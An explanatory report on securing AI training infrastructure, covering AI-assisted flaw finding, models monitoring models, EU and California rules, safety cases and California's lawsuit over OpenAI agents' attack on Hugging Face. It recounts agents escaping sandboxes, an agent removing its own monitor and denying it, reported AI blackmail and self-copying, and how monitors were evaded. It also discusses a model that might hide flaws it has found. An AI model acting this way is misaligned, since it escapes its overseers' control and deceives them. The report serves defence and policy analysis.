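The skills that make models dangerous also help defenders find flaws before attackers do. Anthropic claimed in April that Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws, some decades old. It gave software companies early access to the model through Project Glasswing so they could fix the flaws in their own products. One of them, the security company Palo Alto Networks, scanned more than 130 products with several models and published 26 catalogue entries covering 75 problems, according to CyberScoop. It normally publishes fewer than five entries a month.

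Two British pilot schemes also used advanced AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities across government systems, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. AISI spent two weeks using models to look for configuration mistakes in a test copy of its research platform, and fixed several real ones. Of these cases, AISI's is the most similar to securing a training cluster, where much of the danger comes from wrong settings.

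Defenders can also give a model their source code, which outside attackers often can't see. The security firm XBOW found that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when it also had the source code, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. This advantage is smaller against a developer's own AI, which may have access to the same source code through its work as a coding agent.

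During its autumn training pause, OpenAI tested its own defences by having teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed before training resumed, according to The Straits Times. One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much web software uses, and could have let an attacker run code on affected systems. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying fault in the source code in February, but they did not know it was a security problem and released no new version at the time. This left many users exposed for months.

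Formal verification can prove that a program has no flaws of certain kinds, which finding flaws one by one cannot do. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a computer-checked proof that the C code of seL4, a small operating system kernel, does what its specification requires. The proof rules out, for example, the memory errors that attackers often use to take over a kernel. Later work extended it to the compiled program on some processors, so that users no longer have to trust the compiler. For this one program, that answers Thompson more completely than Wheeler did. The original proof assumed that the hardware, the start-up code and some low-level code were correct.

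Proving software correct takes a lot of labor. The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, including tool development, for 8,700 lines of code. At the same rate, a kernel with 30 million lines would take about 69,000 person-years. AI could reduce this labor by writing the proofs, because a small program can check every step, whoever wrote it. A sound checker would reject a false proof from a dishonest model. The model could still prove the wrong property, so people would have to read the specification, which is usually much shorter than the proof.

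### Whether more searching helps attack or defence

If attackers and defenders both search for flaws with better models, which side benefits depends on how far the search has already gone. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued that in some kinds of conflict, including the search for software flaws, growing investment on both sides favours the attacker at first and the defender later. While both sides find few flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so extra searching mostly gives the attacker new ways in. Once both sides find nearly all the flaws, the defender has already repaired most of those the attacker discovers.

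A simple calculation shows the effect. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each side independently finds any given flaw with probability *p*. The defender repairs a share *q* of the flaws it finds before the attacker can use them. The average number of flaws that the attacker can use is then

100 × *p* × (1 − *q* × *p*)

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Usable flaws if the defender repairs all it finds in time | Usable flaws if it repairs half in time |
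|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| 25% | 18.8 | 21.9 |
| 50% | 25.0 | 37.5 |
| 75% | 18.8 | 46.9 |
| 95% | 4.8 | 49.9 |
| 99% | 1.0 | 50.0 |

If the defender repairs in time every flaw it finds, better searching by both sides helps the attacker until each side finds half of the flaws, and then hurts the attacker. If the defender repairs in time only half of the flaws it finds, better searching by both sides always helps the attacker. Even in the table's best case for the defender, the attacker has a 63% chance of holding at least one usable flaw, and one may be enough. Separate layers of defence therefore remain useful.

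The defender can therefore win only if patching is fast. Haigh advised British organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours, not days, but the Brotli case shows that a fix may take much longer than that even to reach users.

The stock of flaws must also be finite, or at least fixes must remove flaws faster than new code adds them. The 75 problems at Palo Alto Networks suggest the old stock was large. A second scan of the same products with the same model would be a better test, because it should find far fewer flaws if the stock is shrinking. Training software is a hard case because developers constantly rewrite it, and AI that speeds up coding can add flaws as quickly as AI removes them.

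The defender must also get the better model before the attacker does. For ordinary software, this is often possible. Companies in Project Glasswing could use Mythos Preview before the public. AISI also found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Defenders therefore have roughly four to seven months to find and repair the vulnerabilities a new closed model can find before anyone can run a comparable open-weight model.

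On a training cluster, however, the newest model is the one still in training, and it runs code in the developer's sandboxes before anyone can use the finished version to search for flaws. A developer can pause at a checkpoint, let that model attack a sealed copy of the cluster, and repair what it finds before continuing. OpenAI's exercise with its agents came close to this. This solves only part of the problem, because the model may improve again when training resumes.

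### Models that guard other models

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defence against other models. Relying on a model for defence is circular if the developer has no independent reason to trust it. The worst choice of defender is a copy of the model being guarded, since it would share any hidden aim or backdoor and the two might cooperate.

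An older model avoids part of this problem. The developer has months of records of its behaviour, and its weights were fixed before the new model existed, so the new model cannot have tampered with the older model's training. If the older model is weaker, it is also less able to carry out a plan of its own. But the new model may have inherited any hidden fault in the older one by learning from its outputs.

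The older model is less skilled. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it could finish, so a defender at Sol's level would face attacks that it could not carry out itself. OpenAI's monitor for its coding agents ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking, which is older still. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February describes experiments in which an agent pursued a second, hidden task while another model reviewed its actions. How often the reviewer noticed depended on the two models' relative strength.

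A monitor weaker than the attacker can compensate if it can read the attacker's reasoning. In spring 2026, a METR researcher, identified in 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* as David Rein, worked inside Anthropic and tried to defeat its monitors, acting in place of an AI. He disabled or fooled them with modest effort. But according to METR, they would have caught him almost immediately if they had read his notes and brainstorming, as they can read a model's reasoning. METR concluded that models of that time would find it very hard to disable the monitors. This advantage lasts only while models need written reasoning for hard problems and do not learn to disguise it.

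Developers can also give AI defenders work whose results are easy to check. Engineers can reproduce a reported flaw and test a repair, and a small program can check a proof. But there is no such check for a model's assurance that it has found every flaw. If a model finds 100 flaws, reports 99 and keeps one for later, its report looks the same as if it had found only 99.

A developer can estimate how many flaws remain undiscovered by having two unrelated models search the same cluster. Suppose the first finds 40 flaws and the second finds 50, with 20 in common. The second model found half of the flaws the first one found, so it probably found about half of all flaws, which puts the total near 100. Together they found 70, so about 30 remain. If both models tend to overlook the same flaws, the true number is higher. The comparison can also reveal that a model is hiding flaws it has found. If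 a strong model keeps missing flaws in one part of the cluster that a weaker one finds easily, people should examine that part themselves.

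## What laws and company policies require

Most of the defences described so far are optional, but a few laws and company policies now require some of them. These rules vary in how well they suit training and monitoring infrastructure. To protect it, a rule has to apply before a model's release, cover the model itself as a possible intruder, guard against alteration as well as theft, and let someone other than the developer check compliance.

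The most detailed legal text is the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice for general-purpose AI. California's SB 53, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), is the main American counterpart. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, dated May 2026, describes how the company meets both. After the July attack, OpenAI added stricter rules for its own training runs.

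| Rule | Does it cover training and internal use? | Does it treat the model as an intruder? | Does it protect integrity? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Yes, but the full report is due only when a model goes on the market | Yes | Partly: it names sabotage of training but lists only one measure against it | The EU's AI Office, with outside security reviews in some cases |
| SB 53 | Yes, but the public report is due only at release | Partly: it covers models that circumvent oversight | Partly: it covers unauthorised changes to unreleased weights | California's attorney general, with no compulsory audit |
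| OpenAI's framework | Internal use "in some cases" | Partly: it requires sandboxes, but its staff checks cover only people | Named as a goal, with few specific measures | OpenAI, and auditors it hires |
| OpenAI's rules of August 2026 | Yes, for training and tests with tools | Yes | Partly, through isolation and monitoring | OpenAI, which intends to involve outsiders |

### The European code

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models, and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations belongs in that category. Companies can meet those duties by following the EU's voluntary code of practice, which counts as insider threats "hostile operations by humans, AI models, and/or AI systems" that have access to sensitive resources. Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* argues for treating AI models as potential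 insider threats, citing research settings where models attempted sabotage, blackmail and unauthorised copying of themselves. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), which draws on methods for vetting and managing staff, argues that conventional cybersecurity is necessary against outside attackers but cannot solve the problem of AI insiders.

The specific measures are narrower than the definition. Companies that sign the code must sandbox their models to stop them from copying themselves out, and must check training data for signs of tampering. A data check might catch a dishonest rater, but it would not reveal an altered loss function or a replaced checkpoint. The code's stated objective of reducing sabotage of training and use is broad enough to cover the trainer and the graders, but a company could argue that it had met the code by checking its data.

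The code's rules on timing leave a similar gap. The code bars a company from continuing to develop a model whose risks are unacceptable, but during training it calls only for lighter tests at points the company chooses. The full assessment is due before the model goes on the market, so a research model that the company never intends to sell, like the one behind most of the July attack, might never get one.

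A company must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. If this rule applied to the attack on Hugging Face, the deadline would have been 25 July, five days after OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents and two weeks after the agents broke in. A company with poor monitoring would therefore have a later deadline.

The AI Office can demand documents, and the AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office also needs people who can assess those documents. The experts who led the chapter's drafting urged the EU to expand the office's AI safety unit to 100 staff.

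### What California requires

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), it followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to secure a model against unauthorised access before training began, keep the ability to shut it down, and hire an outside auditor every year.

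SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification "by internal or external parties" and how they manage the risk that a model used internally will circumvent oversight. The law sets no minimum standard for either, so a developer can limit its obligations by promising little. But it forbids materially false statements about these matters, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

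The definition of a reportable incident is narrower still. Unauthorised modification of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Under that clause, a developer would not have to report that an intruder had rewritten an unreleased model's weights if nobody was hurt. Another clause covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The agent that removed its own monitor in October 2026 and then denied it seems to meet the first condition. The second is harder to meet because the law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

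Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The summaries give the state information about models that no customer has used, but the developers write them and the public does not see them.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, resembles California's SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California usually allows 15 days. Illinois's SB 315 addresses outside audits. In September 2026, six technology companies signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls and an external auditor, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

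### What the companies promise

OpenAI's framework lists sandboxed model execution "with restricted egress [outgoing network traffic] by default" among its measures against insiders. The framework dates from 28 May 2026, two days after agents first got around the barrier between their sandboxes and the internet. It may have described the design accurately, but readers could not have known that the design was failing, because the framework describes controls without reporting how well they work.

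The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before release for models with "High" capability, but requires safeguards during development only for models with "Critical" capability. OpenAI therefore paused work on Astra in August 2026 when it could not rule out that the model was Critical. It had classed no earlier model as Critical, so the framework did not require those safeguards while OpenAI trained and tested the model behind most of the July attack. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI wrote much of the framework in December 2023 and is now rewriting it.

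OpenAI's August rules closed part of this gap by requiring monitoring of all reinforcement learning and all evaluations with tools, for every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Earlier monitoring focused on models in internal use and the largest training runs, and did not cover every test.

Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework extended its safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Its security levels mainly address theft of model weights. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, rewritten in February 2026, relies on regular risk reports and a roadmap whose aims include preventing sabotage and manipulation of its models. In the same revision, Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Unlike a law, a company's policy is something the company can change when it becomes inconvenient.

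A company can also break its own policy without noticing, as OpenAI did when it accidentally graded models' written reasoning. The company found that the mistake affected some runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking, four generations of its Instant models and two smaller models, but not GPT-5.5.

### A safety case for a training run

Requiring a safety case can make such promises easier to check. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal practice to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. A safety case has a main claim, narrower claims that together support it, and evidence for each. It must also explain why the evidence supports the claim. Feakins and colleagues found that explanation missing from part of one published AI example.

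One criticism of AI safety cases is that researchers usually write them about releasing a finished model. To show that an aircraft is safe, engineers cite design decisions made throughout its development as well as test results. For AI, this would mean starting the safety case before training and updating it as the model changes.

*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) describes three arguments a developer could make about a model that might secretly work against it: the model cannot scheme, it cannot do serious harm by scheming, or the controls around it would still work if it tried. The first two arguments weaken during training as the model becomes more capable. The third depends on the security of the developer's computers. In 2024, Anthropic also sketched safety cases for a hypothetical model whose developers could not rule out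 that it could undermine monitoring.

For a training run, the third argument might break down as follows.

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| No single failure lets code in a sandbox reach the grader, the trainer, the monitors or the internet | A list of every service that sandboxes can contact, and escape attempts by the latest checkpoint | A shared service missing from the list |
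| Monitors cover every run | A comparison of running jobs with monitored jobs | Agents that can start jobs without a monitor |
| Staff can stop a run before an intruder gets through the next barrier | Timed drills without warning | An attack that moves faster than the response |
| The model cannot alter the evidence for these claims | Separate administrators, and hashes stored elsewhere | One account with power over both the trainer and the records |

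Escape tests alone cannot support the first claim. Suppose the latest checkpoint makes 10,000 attempts to escape and every one fails. If the true escape rate were 3 in 10,000, this result would still have about a 5% chance of occurring (0.9997^10,000). At that rate, a run with a million rollouts would have about 300 escapes. To show with the same confidence that the expected number of escapes in the run is below one, the developer would need about three million failed attempts. The developer therefore has to base the case mainly on the design, for example on independent barriers that would all have to fail, and use tests to look for mistakes in that design.

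The case would also need an expiry date, because each weight update changes the model it describes. The European code requires a company's model report to state the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. During training, one such condition could be that a checkpoint does better than earlier ones on an escape test. The developer would then stop training until it had repeated the tests.

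OpenAI has adopted parts of this approach. It now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and it gathered evidence from smaller runs while its largest planned run was on hold. For a complete safety case, it would have to explain why a larger model should behave like the smaller ones. In its new monitoring system, classifiers first check the model's activations at every token and pass possible problems to slower automated investigators. OpenAI would also need to show how often this system misses an intrusion.

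Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has objected that safety cases make people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. This worry has some basis, since a company that needs a safety case before it can continue has a reason to look for favourable evidence. Safety engineers call the result "paper safety". Feakins and colleagues respond that a good case collects evidence about risks throughout development. That would work better if someone outside the project could reject the case.

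### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the July attack and other incidents. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and up to 100 parties the state may name later. The allegations have not been tested in court.

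California makes two claims against OpenAI, both under general laws much older than SB 53. It alleges that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, by misleading people about the safety of its testing and by letting agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. It also alleges that the testing is a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a community or a considerable number of people, and argues that the potential harm of unsafe tests outweighs their social value.

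California's complaint against OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack also cites agents that disabled monitoring in October and a later OpenAI study that found more capable models harder to supervise, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Attorney General Bonta blames a company culture that puts growth ahead of safety.

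California wants OpenAI to return money it obtained unfairly, give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and pay $2,500 per defendant for each proven violation. If each of the roughly 80 reported incidents counted as one violation, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 in penalties, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The penalty would be far higher if a court counted every misled customer. The injunction could matter more, since it would require monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). SB 53 leaves those measures to each developer.

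OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem. He pointed to its technical and independent reports, its stronger safeguards, and a new framework for identifying agents that act against instructions. He also said OpenAI would keep working with the attorney general on industry-wide standards. As of 17 November, no court had ruled on either claim.

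The nuisance claim may be difficult to prove because the known damage at Hugging Face was limited, so the state has to rely heavily on what could have happened. The lawsuit could also discourage companies from being open about incidents. California's figure of more than 80 incidents came from OpenAI, and other companies may decide it is safer to look for fewer incidents or describe them vaguely. To limit this effect, the European code states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

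### Whether outside testing makes the machines less secure

The case for requiring outside testing rests on companies' record of checking themselves. OpenAI overlooked warnings before the July attack, and outside reviewers later found weaknesses in its monitoring, but they were there at OpenAI's invitation. *I'm Sorry Dave* compares AI companies' funding of AI safety and security research with tobacco companies' past funding of most studies of smoking.

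The main objection is that testers need access an attacker would also want. The European code says evaluators may need a model's activations, its gradients and the version with the fewest safeguards, and acknowledges that such access can endanger the model's security. Anthropic's incidents show that the risk is real, since its models reached the internet through a mistake in a third party's test environment. Such a mistake can happen at every additional organisation that has a copy of the model or a login to the cluster.

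Much of this risk depends on where the testing takes place. Auditors can work on the developer's premises, use logins that expire, and start from an ordinary sandbox that the model can already access. They need read-only access to check the logs and the list of monitored jobs. Such an audit exposes much less than sending weights to an outside laboratory. It would still require checks on the auditors, and the European code requires outside evaluators to have their own security procedures.

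Publishing the results also carries a risk. The July agents based their attack plan partly on what they had read in the ExploitGym paper. A published account of a monitor's thresholds could help a model in the same way, and may also enter the training data of later models. But if companies kept all details secret, the public couldn't check their claims. SB 53 lets a developer redact information that would harm its cybersecurity, but the developer must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. Under the European code, companies must give the AI Office a report that is unredacted except for what national security law protects, and publish a summary if one is needed to assess or reduce the risk.

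Compulsory testing seems worth the added exposure, provided the testers work inside the developer's environment and report flaws privately before publication. The regulator would also need strong security, because its collection of reports on every major developer's weaknesses would be a valuable target. An auditor can publish three figures without giving an attacker much help: the number of barriers tested, the share of runs monitored and the time staff took to stop a drill. None of the laws and policies described here requires a developer to publish them.
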